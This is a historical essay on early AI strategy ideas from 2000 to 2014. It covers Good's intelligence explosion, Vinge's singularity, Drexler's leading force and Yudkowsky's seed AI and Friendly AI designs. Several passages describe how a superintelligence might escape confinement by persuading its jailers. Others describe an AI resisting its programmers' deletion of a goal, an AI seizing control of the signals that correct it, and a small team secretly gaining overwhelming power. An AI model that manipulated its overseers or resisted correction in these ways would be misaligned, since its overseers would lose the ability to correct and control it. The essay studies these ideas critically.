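# Early AI strategy ideas, 2000–2014: from seed AI to singleton

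## The people and earlier ideas behind the first AI strategies

Early AI strategy is a body of writing, mostly from 2000 to 2014, about how humanity should handle creating machines more intelligent than itself. Most of it was written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who taught at Yale before he moved to Oxford. Both expected that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Yudkowsky wanted a small team to build one first by writing a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself. Bostrom asked, among other things, whether the world would end up under a single decision-making agency, which he called a singleton.

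*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline Muehlhauser (2012) compiled while he ran the Singularity Institute, traces worry about intelligent machines back to 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler called for the destruction of every machine. Yudkowsky and Bostrom took more specific ideas from their predecessors: an argument about speed from I. J. Good, an argument about control from Vernor Vinge, and something close to a military strategy from Eric Drexler.

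### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a route to very intelligent machines in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They would then build one with that of a baby, at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

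Later writers quote the version in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which they usually date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's opening sentence claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

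The argument has a gap, and much of the later debate was about it. Even if the machine is by definition a better designer than any human, its successor won't necessarily be much better still, and the next improvement won't necessarily come sooner than the last. That depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Good partly saw the problem. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", and in a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into problems of organisation it couldn't overcome. He thought a ceiling was unlikely but didn't argue the point at any length.

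Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, which he called a possible route to world government. The tone is playful, but the idea is recognisably a forerunner of the singleton. By 1970 he had also seen why an off switch might not help. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, the machine recommends its own operators, sees that they are well paid, and later replaces them with robots. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation".

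### Vinge's singularity

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence but drew a darker conclusion. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

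Vinge saw several ways that superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from scratch. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, also discussed uploading, or copying a human mind from a brain into a computer.

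Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged that this improvement could stall. At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted an estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of a brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, so the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. If the minority was right, Vinge thought, there might never be a singularity. Hardware progress would instead level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

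For strategy, the important part of the essay is his argument that nobody can prevent or contain superhuman AI. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought physical confinement would fail too, and compared it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also argued that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it less able than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour the dangerous ones.

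These arguments aren't equally general. The jail story works only if the prisoner wants to leave and the jailers act on its advice. The objection to built-in rules holds only while there are competitors. A project so far ahead that it had no rivals could accept a slower, safer machine. Much of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom later wrote can be read as an attempt to get into that position.

### Drexler's leading force

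*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) had already discussed the idea of a project without rivals in detail. The book is mainly about molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of machines atom by atom, which it popularised. Its central device is the "assembler", a molecular machine that can build other machines, including copies of itself if designed to do so. Much of the alarm comes from how quickly such copies could multiply. If a device and all its copies replicated once an hour, there would be nearly seventeen million of them after a day. Microscopic replicators of this kind might destroy whole ecosystems if used as a weapon.

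Drexler considered the possible responses in turn. If some researchers abstained, others would do the work. A national ban would give the lead to a more repressive state. He thought a worldwide ban was more promising, but biochemistry leads gradually into nanotechnology, and ordinary computing into AI, so there is no natural place to draw the line. Inspectors also couldn't find weapons that were microscopic or consisted of software. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying nuclear powers. An all-out secret programme might provoke the Soviet Union to attack while it still could. The world couldn't rely on a balance of power either, because with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

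He proposed instead that the democracies, which he called the leading force, should keep a large enough lead to let them be careful. They would develop the first assemblers in sealed laboratories, keep the details secret for a time, and use that time to work on "active shields", automated defences designed to protect without threatening anyone. A planetary shield would work rather like an immune system, finding and destroying dangerous replicators. The leading force should also avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory, and should put its new power under open institutions with checks and balances.

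This plan relies heavily on AI. Drexler supposed that automated engineering systems would work a million times faster than human engineers, so one year of their work would put a million years of engineering into the shield. He also pointed out that defenders fight on home ground with stockpiled resources, but he conceded that the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers with replicators would be hard to predict. His shields look reliable at least as much because of one force's lead as because of any natural advantage of defence. The leading force has already made sure that no opponent can catch up, and the shields face only what an attacker can gather in secret.

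Bostrom was less hopeful about defence. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he judged a destructive nanobot considerably easier to make than an effective shield, so he expected a period of vulnerability before a shield was ready. Drexler later drew back from part of his earlier account. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports a paper in which he said that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines. This weakens the fear of accidental, runaway "grey goo" more than the fear of a deliberately built weapon. Four decades after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

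### Existential risk and the expected race

In his paper, Bostrom grouped these dangers under the term "existential risk", meaning one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition includes futures in which people survive but never recover what they have lost. It excludes a world war or a decade of tyranny, however horrible, if humanity could eventually rebuild. Bostrom argued that people have learned to manage ordinary dangers by trial and error, but that this approach fails for existential risks because there would be no chance to try again after a disaster.

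Bostrom also ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least probable, though he was not very confident in the order. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and its operators turn it off, and fourth was badly programmed superintelligence. His example of the fourth was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The ranking is surprising given his later work on AI, but it fits the views of the people around him, who found nanotechnology the more vivid threat.

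Someone who accepted all this around 2000 would expect states to race each other, since bans wouldn't hold and a short lead might be decisive. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter on the Foresight Institute's website, describes a possible race in which commercial rivalry leads to secrecy, military planners take over, and nanotechnology arrives as a set of weapons meant for pre-emptive use. Bostrom reported an argument that such a race would be less stable than the nuclear one, because each side would have overwhelming reasons both to build up its arsenal and to strike first.

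The order in which the technologies arrived also mattered. Replicators might destroy the world before anybody had an AI to design the shield, and an AI with bad goals might destroy it too, but an AI with good goals might deal with every other danger on the list. Muehlhauser records that the roboticist Hans Moravec made a version of this case in 1988, arguing that intelligent machines threaten our existence but that a culture that grows quickly in competence has a better chance against the next lethal virus or asteroid. So this group was less concerned with whether to build a superintelligence than with whether it would come before or after the other dangerous inventions. The case for hurrying depended heavily on nanotechnology being near. If assemblers were many decades off, there was much less danger for a superintelligence to prevent, and its own dangers remained.

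### Mailing lists, institutes and the AI of 2000

The people who had absorbed these ideas mostly met by email. The Extropians list, named after a Californian branch of transhumanism, opened in 1991. In September 1998 its members debated the singularity with Vinge. The surviving selection, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), contains fifteen posts by eight people, including Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who later became Yudkowsky's main opponent on the intelligence explosion. Members commonly used Drexler's terms, though they didn't always remember them precisely. When a newcomer asked in 1999 what an active shield was, Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Active Shield Concepts*, said he hadn't read Drexler's book in a while and compared the shield to a car's airbag.

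The first message on a second list, SL4, was posted on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", and members discussed superintelligent AI and the risks to humanity's survival. On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organisation.

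The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote the themes of his book, brought people together in person. Yudkowsky, one of its senior associates, rushed out a draft of his AI design in May 2000 in time for one of its gatherings. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom told Foresight's readers that his work on existential risk had grown out of a talk at another gathering, and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. These ideas gained academic respectability in 2005, when Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

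These efforts were tiny. The Singularity Institute had three founders, and the Atkinses provided its early funding. When it obtained charitable status, Yudkowsky invited donations by cheque, credit card or PayPal (*Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*). By June 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, it had received almost $15 million from Open Philanthropy alone.

The first AI strategists could learn very little from the AI of their time. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. Other programs read handwritten addresses on envelopes or took dictation, with frequent mistakes. None could hold a conversation on an open subject or reliably identify what was in an ordinary photograph, and nobody had a credible way to build one that could. The strategists therefore had to imagine how the machine they were reasoning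 about would work, and the design they imagined did a lot to shape their strategy.

### The main texts, 2000 to 2014

Yudkowsky changed his mind often in these years. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which covers the first two entries here. They still belong in the list because they contain the original plan.

- **1999–2000.** Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposes an institution to bring about superintelligence and sets out the steps.
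- **2001.** Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tries to design a self-improving AI that stays benevolent.
- **2002.** Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks*, which also recommends influencing the order in which technologies arrive.
- **2004.** Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggests what goal to give the first superintelligence.
- **2006.** Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* defines the term and weighs the attractions of such a world order against its dangers.
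- **2008.** Yudkowsky restates his case for a scholarly readership in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and debates Hanson on whether one project could outrun the world.
- **2012.** Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that machines with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.
- **2013.** Yudkowsky returns to the gap in Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman model competition between AI teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.
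- **2014.** Bostrom's *Superintelligence* joins the separate ideas into one account.

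## Seed AI and the plan for a small team to build it first

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in the late 1990s and defined it most clearly in a November 1999 message to the Extropians list. He wrote that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the overall design that makes its parts work together. It would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent.

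A machine could have general intelligence, the ability to think about any subject, without being a seed AI. People, for example, can learn almost anything but can't redesign their own brains. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky judged such a machine considerably easier to build than a seed AI, because its programmers could take shortcuts, such as giving it knowledge it had no means of learning or parts it could neither understand nor change.

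A seed AI must also do more than learn. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a reference entry on the forum that Yudkowsky later founded, traces programs that learn without explicit programming back to Arthur Samuel in 1959. Such a program adjusts what it knows or how it weighs different factors, but it normally doesn't change the procedure by which it learns. A seed AI could replace that procedure. The entry also defines a seed AI as improving itself "without human intervention", which is stricter than Yudkowsky's idea, because he expected people to do most of the early work.

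Rob Harris, a critic on the list, asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" anything. Yudkowsky referred him to four abilities in his design. The program would represent a subject in data structures that mirror its elements, notice simple facts and similarities, understand how those facts bear on its goals, and invent designs that achieve a given goal. To understand its own code, it would have to know what each part is for, so that it could replace that part with something better. These are sensible tests of understanding, but they aren't a method for programming it.

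### The loop of self-improvement

The program studies its own code, finds a way to make itself more intelligent and makes the change. The new version is a better programmer, so it can find improvements that the old one missed, and the process repeats. Yudkowsky expected this to continue until the AI was either as intelligent as the available hardware allowed or intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology. With nanotechnology it could presumably build better computers, and the hardware limit would no longer matter much.

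He thought the loop was very unlikely to stall at about human ability. He argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that evolution produced human intelligence without any such feedback, so a self-modifying AI has no particular reason to level off where people did. He also noted that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, and inferred that an AI near human intelligence would get a sharp jump in programming ability. The point about evolution is reasonable, but it only shows that human level isn't a special stopping place. Improvements might still get too hard to find at some other level, as with Good's machine. The Neanderthal comparison is hard to take as evidence, because Neanderthals had no computers and their programming ability was never tested.

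Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, was sure that human-level AI would come at some point, but he had already doubted that it would jump immediately to drastic superintelligence. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He disagreed with it but allowed that there were technical arguments on More's side. His attempt at an answer grew into his first design for a seed AI, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky (1998) posted a half-finished draft that September.

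### Source code and Eurisko

The loop works only if the AI is good at programming, and Yudkowsky thought programming would suit an AI better than almost anything else. In June 1999 Emlyn O'Regan asked whether he would start the AI in a simple simulated space or give it vision and natural language from the beginning. Yudkowsky replied that AIs needed a sensory environment, but that they were already native to code, which was a richer environment than any human had ever seen. People have a visual cortex for interpreting what they see but nothing comparable for interpreting programs, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works pixel by pixel. An AI's designers could give it a "codic cortex", a module specialised for perceiving how programs fit together.

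This also made commercial sense. A program that helps people write and debug software is worth money long before it is intelligent, and each improvement in that skill brings it closer to working on itself. But understanding how a program works is a different skill from knowing which change would make a mind more intelligent. Yudkowsky recognised this, and expected that an AI able to read and rewrite all its own code would at first become a superbly optimised version of the same design, perhaps with some new tricks. To go further, it would need what he called a "fundamental spark of creativity".

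Yudkowsky's evidence that a program could improve itself came mainly from Eurisko, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply them to the heuristics themselves. Such a program might, for example, change the rule "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Yudkowsky credited Eurisko with promising results in fields from game-playing to computer chip design. He called it the best existing example of a seed AI and the only real attempt anyone had made at a whole artificial mind. He found the lack of other attempts comforting, because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain.

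Self-improving programs also had very little history of success. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, acknowledged that Lenat's results were controversial and might have been mildly exaggerated. He complained that later researchers had hardly reused Eurisko's methods, and guessed that this was because Lenat hadn't published the code and nobody could rebuild so complex a system in an afternoon. He may be right, but without the code, outsiders also couldn't easily check how much of the achievement was due to the program and how much to Lenat. And although Eurisko improved its own heuristics, this hadn't led to runaway self-improvement.

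### The original plan: an AI industry by 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated when each important technology would arrive if nobody intervened: nanotechnology in about 2010 or earlier, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He expected nanotechnology to lead rapidly to nuclear war, or to a war with nanotechnological weapons that might kill everyone. He thought AI had to arrive at least ten years early to prevent this, and that uploading was too far off to help. He set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and said explicitly that this was a deadline rather than a prediction.

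He was much less worried about the AI itself. He wrote that he didn't think "we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of singularity people got, and in 1999 he told Harris that he certainly wasn't worrying about a seed AI becoming a nemesis of humanity.

At this stage he didn't believe that a small team could do the job. He argued that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and that a group working alone would use up its resources on writing and debugging basic tools. He wanted the whole computer industry to do the work instead, much as it had built the World Wide Web on a few shared standards.

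The plan would start with two open-source projects: Flare, a new programming language, and Aicore, a framework for artificial reasoning to which programmers could add modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis. Companies would adopt both because they made software cheaper to develop, and the resulting industry would pay for better AI. Copies of Aicore worldwide would exchange the tricks they discovered. In time the AI would handle machine code as easily as Flare, and so be able to optimise itself. A dedicated project named Elisson would turn the best version of Aicore into a seed AI.

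Yudkowsky called his development times wild guesses. He didn't expect many people to be using Aicore for at least four years, which left six years for everything else. He also worried that the exchange of tricks might produce all its interesting results in the first two days and nothing afterwards. A system can improve itself for a while and then run out of improvements it can find, which is a more practical form of More's objection.

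### Donors, politicians and the last step

Yudkowsky's cost estimates were rough, and they came down over time. In November 1998 he claimed that he could build a transhuman intelligence for about $1 billion at the low end. Eugene Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, asked how, and wanted a schedule. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't heard any schedules from people who promised self-replicating machines either, and that his number was purely intuitive, based on how many programmers and how much time he thought his design would need. He gave more of a basis for his figures in *The Plan to Singularity*. He used minimum, likely and maximum costs to estimate that about $100,000 would get the work started and that $300,000 should be available to keep it going for three years. He also used the Foresight Institute, which had spent $404,000 in 1997, to judge the scale of an institute with one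 or two projects. He said his figures for the institute's later growth were guesses, even in their order of magnitude. He thought the institute could hire full teams of developers with around $10 million, and that with $100 million to $1 billion or more it should definitely reach the singularity and might even beat the nanotechnology deadline.

He ruled out venture capital because investors would probably insist on proprietary software and wouldn't accept profit as a side effect. He hoped to find at least one donor rich enough that the institute could stop worrying about money, and eventually to make it the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's millionaires. But donors who joined the board might lose their nerve when the seed AI was ready to run, or meddle with its design. He wanted the engineers to be able to leave and set up elsewhere if that happened, so the code would be public and staff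 could take the institute's contacts with them. On who should decide how to program the AI, he wrote "Well, me, of course", then answered more impartially that it should be whoever knew the most about it. He didn't want to put the question to a vote, even of the whole planet, because he regarded it as engineering.

He thought the easiest and safest path was one where politicians didn't interfere and television didn't cover the subject, though he doubted that this would last. He had dropped an earlier idea of running the AI across many computers on the internet, largely because it would have been a tempting target for regulation. If a government banned the research, he thought the programmers should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to work anonymously. He had scruples about deceiving the public, and his rule for popular articles let an author leave out alarming details but not write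 anything that the full story would contradict. Still, he thought it might be best if the singularity arrived without ever becoming a public policy issue.

Once Elisson looked promising, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer, perhaps for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. The resulting superintelligence would use a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement to make assemblers, probably within a couple of days. The world would find out only once the assemblers had multiplied enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. So even the version of the plan that relied on an open, worldwide industry ended with a few people secretly holding overwhelming power.

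### The change of April 2001

In a note at the start of the copy last modified on 25 April 2001, Yudkowsky withdrew most of this. He wrote that the AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute no longer intended to develop in the open. A private research team would design three stages of a seed AI instead of the long sequence of technologies. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. The original strategy would remain a fallback if the problem turned out to be harder than expected.

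The second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* set out this better understanding. When Yudkowsky (2000) released it, he announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He had changed his estimate because of this theory and didn't cite an experiment or a working program.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* helps explain how a mind too complex for any single project could come within reach of a small one. Yudkowsky still thought that intelligence was very complex, and he criticised AI researchers for looking for one simple principle behind it. But he argued that evolution has no foresight and can only add a part that is immediately useful, so our ancestors' minds became very complicated before general intelligence appeared. Human designers can plan all the parts together from the start. They can begin with crude versions that form a "complete but imbecilic mind",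 then use whatever intelligence it has to help build the rest.

On this view, the size of the team depends on the complexity of the smallest seed that can grow, and that seed might be far simpler than a finished mind. But nobody knew how complex it would be. In the same paper, Yudkowsky proposed a rule that problems in AI are always harder and deeper than they look, even after allowing for the rule, though he doesn't seem to have applied it to his new estimate.

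The note doesn't mention a drawback of this change. The engineers had been free to leave partly because the code was open. A private team whose code belonged to the institute would have found it harder to break away from the board.

### Milestones, and the share of Friendliness

In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to the SL4 list in August 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) described how the private team would build the AI in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, the latest version of his design. The programmers would first get the parts working separately, then have them produce a single "choreographed" thought, with real machinery but every step planned in advance. After that, the AI had to form its own concepts, combine them into thoughts and let one thought lead to another. The programmers might, for instance, write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and see whether the AI formed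 it again in a setting where it was useful. Yudkowsky expected the concept of number to be extremely difficult, and guessed that an AI partway through the milestones could learn tic-tac-toe.

The work as a whole had three stages:

1. The AI reaches general intelligence. Heuristics like Eurisko's modify it in the background without understanding it.
2. The AI uses its general intelligence to understand and modify its own design, and finally rewrites itself in machine code.
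3. Its skills, especially in design, come up to human level, or it acquires more computing power, until it reaches the singularity. People still help, but as teachers more than programmers.

A "hard takeoff" begins when the AI no longer needs significant human input to keep improving and won't stop until it is well past human intelligence. Yudkowsky didn't know in which of the three stages this would happen. He thought it prudent to plan the work as if even humanlike intelligence would take a great deal of labour in the third stage, but for safety he recommended assuming that a hard takeoff might begin in the second stage or even the first. He believed he knew how to do enough work to cause a takeoff, but he couldn't tell how much of that work was necessary, so the AI might take off before he had finished. The work on making it benevolent therefore had to be complete, or at least structurally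 complete, before the takeoff started.

By February 2002, Yudkowsky's use of "seed AI" had come to include benevolence. Simon McClenahan had suggested that Friendliness and "Seediness" were separate applications that programmers could add on top of a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI was general, self-improving and Friendly all together. He guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10% and Friendliness 10%.

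If the guess was right, it gave him another reason to hurry. Anyone who had built a general intelligence for some other purpose would need only an eighth more effort to make it improve itself, and could leave out Friendliness. A careful team, though, would lose little time by adding Friendliness. Both conclusions depend on Friendliness being a small and fairly well understood engineering task, and he had no more evidence for that 10% than for the rest of the guess.

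### The case for a small team, and its critics

Yudkowsky didn't set out his argument as a list, but it comes to roughly this:

1. If nobody intervenes, nanotechnological weapons will arrive before AI and will probably kill most people or everyone.
2. A superintelligence could prevent this, and nothing else that could do so will be ready in time.
3. A crude but complete general intelligence is enough to start the loop of self-improvement.
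4. Once the loop is running, the AI will do most of the remaining design work.
5. Designing the crude version takes rare insight more than a large workforce.
6. A small group can get enough computing power.
7. A small private group can avoid interference from governments, the public and its own backers.

A small team with generous donors could therefore build the first superintelligence in time, and ought to try.

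More's doubt applies to premise 4, and it threatened the new plan much more than the old one. If an AI had stopped improving halfway, an industry with thousands of programmers would have been set back but could have carried on by hand, while a team of a dozen could not. Yudkowsky had a reason to think the loop would start, but only rough analogies to show it would keep going. He returned to the problem more carefully between 2008 and 2013.

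Leitl had attacked premise 5 in 1998. He objected to the words "I could build" because, he argued, a team would build the superintelligence and Yudkowsky would end up as a "glorified administrator". Yudkowsky told him not to be too sure, saying that he found organisations harder to design than computer architectures and that a seed AI would be a "quick kill". This may partly explain why a small team appealed to him, but it isn't evidence that a small team is enough. Leitl's question about the schedule was better, and he didn't get an answer.

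Others questioned the design itself, and therefore premise 3. In April 2001 Jim Fehlinger complained that Yudkowsky's hope for a mind without human emotional failings was badly out of step with recent thinking about human intelligence. He also couldn't tell which side the design took in the debate over whether intelligence consists of manipulating language-like symbols. Yudkowsky said he was "well out of" that debate, and Fehlinger replied that anyone who wanted to make a serious contribution had to engage with it. Yudkowsky eventually answered the complaint about emotions with ten links to his new writing on Friendly AI. He had a fair point that an AI need not share human weaknesses, but that didn't show that his scheme of concepts and thoughts would work.

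In the same discussion, the writer Damien Broderick brought up neural networks that can fill in missing information. Yudkowsky knew them well but thought they lacked the structure needed to visualise something like a triangular light bulb. He was right about the simple networks under discussion. But the programs that can now draw a triangular light bulb on request are much larger neural networks, and nobody wrote their concepts by hand.

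Some critics worried more about what would happen if the team succeeded. In 1999 one of them proposed giving the AI more hardware step by step while watching for any sign of "attitude". Yudkowsky replied that a transhuman mind would work out what to say to make its watchers do what it wanted. This is close to Vinge's argument about the jail. It also counts against Yudkowsky's own plan, because a team that can't supervise its AI has to get the goals right beforehand. In June 2002 another critic objected that absolute control by a single AI was evil no matter who built it. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He said his responsibility was to build an AI that could judge the force of such arguments for itself, which would reassure only someone who already trusted him to do so.

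### What became of the plan

The institute didn't build a seed AI, by 2010 or later. The target in *The Plan to Singularity* was a deadline rather than a forecast, but Yudkowsky also made forecasts. *Boys Who Cried AI*, an unsigned website that collects failed predictions, attributes to him a guess from 2001 that the institute's seed AI would reach its final stage between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) counts this among the reasons not to rely too heavily on Yudkowsky's later warnings.

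The mistake about nanotechnology matters more for the plan, because premise 1 was the reason for the hurry. Garfinkel quotes Yudkowsky's claim that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and notes that it was much of the justification for founding the institute. Without that deadline, a slower and more open project would have been much easier to defend. Garfinkel concedes that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time. After a long discussion with readers, Garfinkel also wrote that he would either drop his general claim about deference or defend it more explicitly, but the predicted dates were still wrong.

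Yudkowsky has called his early writings obsolete and told readers of his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He kept their central idea, an AI that rewrites itself, and still uses it to explain his subject. But he now says that it has little to do with Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power that he once wanted the institute to protect.

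An editor has since flagged the LessWrong entry on seed AI as out of date because it "still talks about SingInst trying to build a Seed AI". The institute had turned to making such a machine safe. Yudkowsky had once given that part of the job 10% of the effort.

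## Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

As a teenager, Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would be benevolent without special design, so he only had to build a very powerful self-improving machine and let it run. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he blamed this belief on a huge mistake about how morality works, which he had made at sixteen. He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty, around the time he co-founded the Singularity Institute.

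The mistake rested on the idea of "objective morality", meaning moral truths that a mind could prove without assuming any others first. If such truths exist, a mind far more intelligent than ours might discover them and act on them. In his notes to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky described a year or two in which his only reason for preferring one action to another was that an objective morality might exist, since every other value might turn out to be baseless. He gave up this position when he realised that even a real objective morality might need some starting content before anyone could work it out, so a machine with no initial values might never discover it. He then found he could accept that there might be no objective morality and ask what would still be worth wanting.

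By 2004 he had simple examples of how an AI could be intelligent and still behave badly. If programmers press a reward button whenever an AI pleases them, it might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces, and more intelligence would only make it better at producing them.

### Goals as guesses

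Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however intelligent it becomes. *Creating Friendly AI* focuses less on what such an AI should do in particular cases than on how it could learn this, and most of all on how its designers could make it want to learn. Yudkowsky was nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes. These would be permanent unless the AI wanted to get Friendliness right, in which case it could help fix them.

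His design depends on the difference between a supergoal, which the AI values for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it values only as a means. Someone who wants to get to work may have the subgoal of opening the car door, but will drop it if they decide to take the train. The AI would likewise correct its subgoals as it learned more about what serves its supergoal. In one of his examples, a goal is worth 14.81 units and an event has an 83% chance of bringing it about, so the event is worth 12.29 units. If the AI learns that the chance is lower, it lowers the event's value too.

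Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will work towards all three if it refuses, but only two if it agrees. Its present goals therefore favour refusing, so it has a reason to resist its programmers even without pride or an instinct for self-preservation.

Giving the AI the further goal of satisfying its programmer can also go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky imagined, a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, then finds it preparing to turn the universe into copies of him. He changes its goal to satisfying him, and it offers to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible.

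Yudkowsky's own answer was "external reference semantics". The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, which its programmers know more about, and treats what they tell it as evidence. In his worked example, the AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. If the programmers agree, its confidence rises to 99.86%. If they say the action is unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.90% sure that they are right. Even if they say nothing, its confidence that the action is Friendly rises to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a mistake.

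This also gives the AI a reason to accept correction. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90% chance of being right, then the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. In most decisions, doubt about the description affects every option equally, so it doesn't change the choice. But it does matter when the AI decides whether to keep listening to its programmers, because cutting itself off from them would lose its best chance of finding out what is wrong with the description.

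The argument works only while the AI thinks its programmers know something that it doesn't. A superintelligence might learn everything it could from them and then have no further reason to let them change it. That would be harmless if it had learned the right thing, but the programmers also have to specify correctly what the AI is uncertain about. If they define Friendliness as whatever they type, the AI has a reason to take control of what they type. Yudkowsky warned that badly defined supergoals would become mere proxies for the signals that adjust them.

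He also saw that the AI's trust in its programmers is circular at first, because it rests on their own word. If the AI caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might have to doubt nearly everything they had taught it. He hoped the AI would then treat its own code as the product of human intentions, and ask what its programmers would have written if they had made no mistakes. He called this part of the design very tentative.

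### "Conservative" assumptions

Yudkowsky explained what he meant by a conservative assumption with the example of a toll bridge. Someone forecasting revenue should assume half as many drivers as expected. An engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Designers of a Friendly AI should be cautious in the engineer's sense:

| Question | Easier assumption | Assumption to design for |
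|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help | Quickly, under its own direction |
| How long does the takeoff last? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Does the AI need people? | Yes, to succeed and survive | No, it has its own nanotechnology |
| What if something goes wrong? | Someone pulls the plug | The first version can't afford a fatal mistake |
| Do the programmers understand the problem? | Completely | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

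Designing a goal system for the harder assumptions is sensible, because it should also work under the easier ones. But Yudkowsky also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, and that forecast affects much more than the design of the goal system. If an AI can go from harmless to all-powerful in hours, outsiders have no time to inspect it, and every month of delay gives a careless rival another chance. A bridge engineer who plans for the worst case uses some extra steel, but planning only for a sudden takeoff might mean neglecting a slower one, in which people could learn from their mistakes.

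### The Sysop scenario

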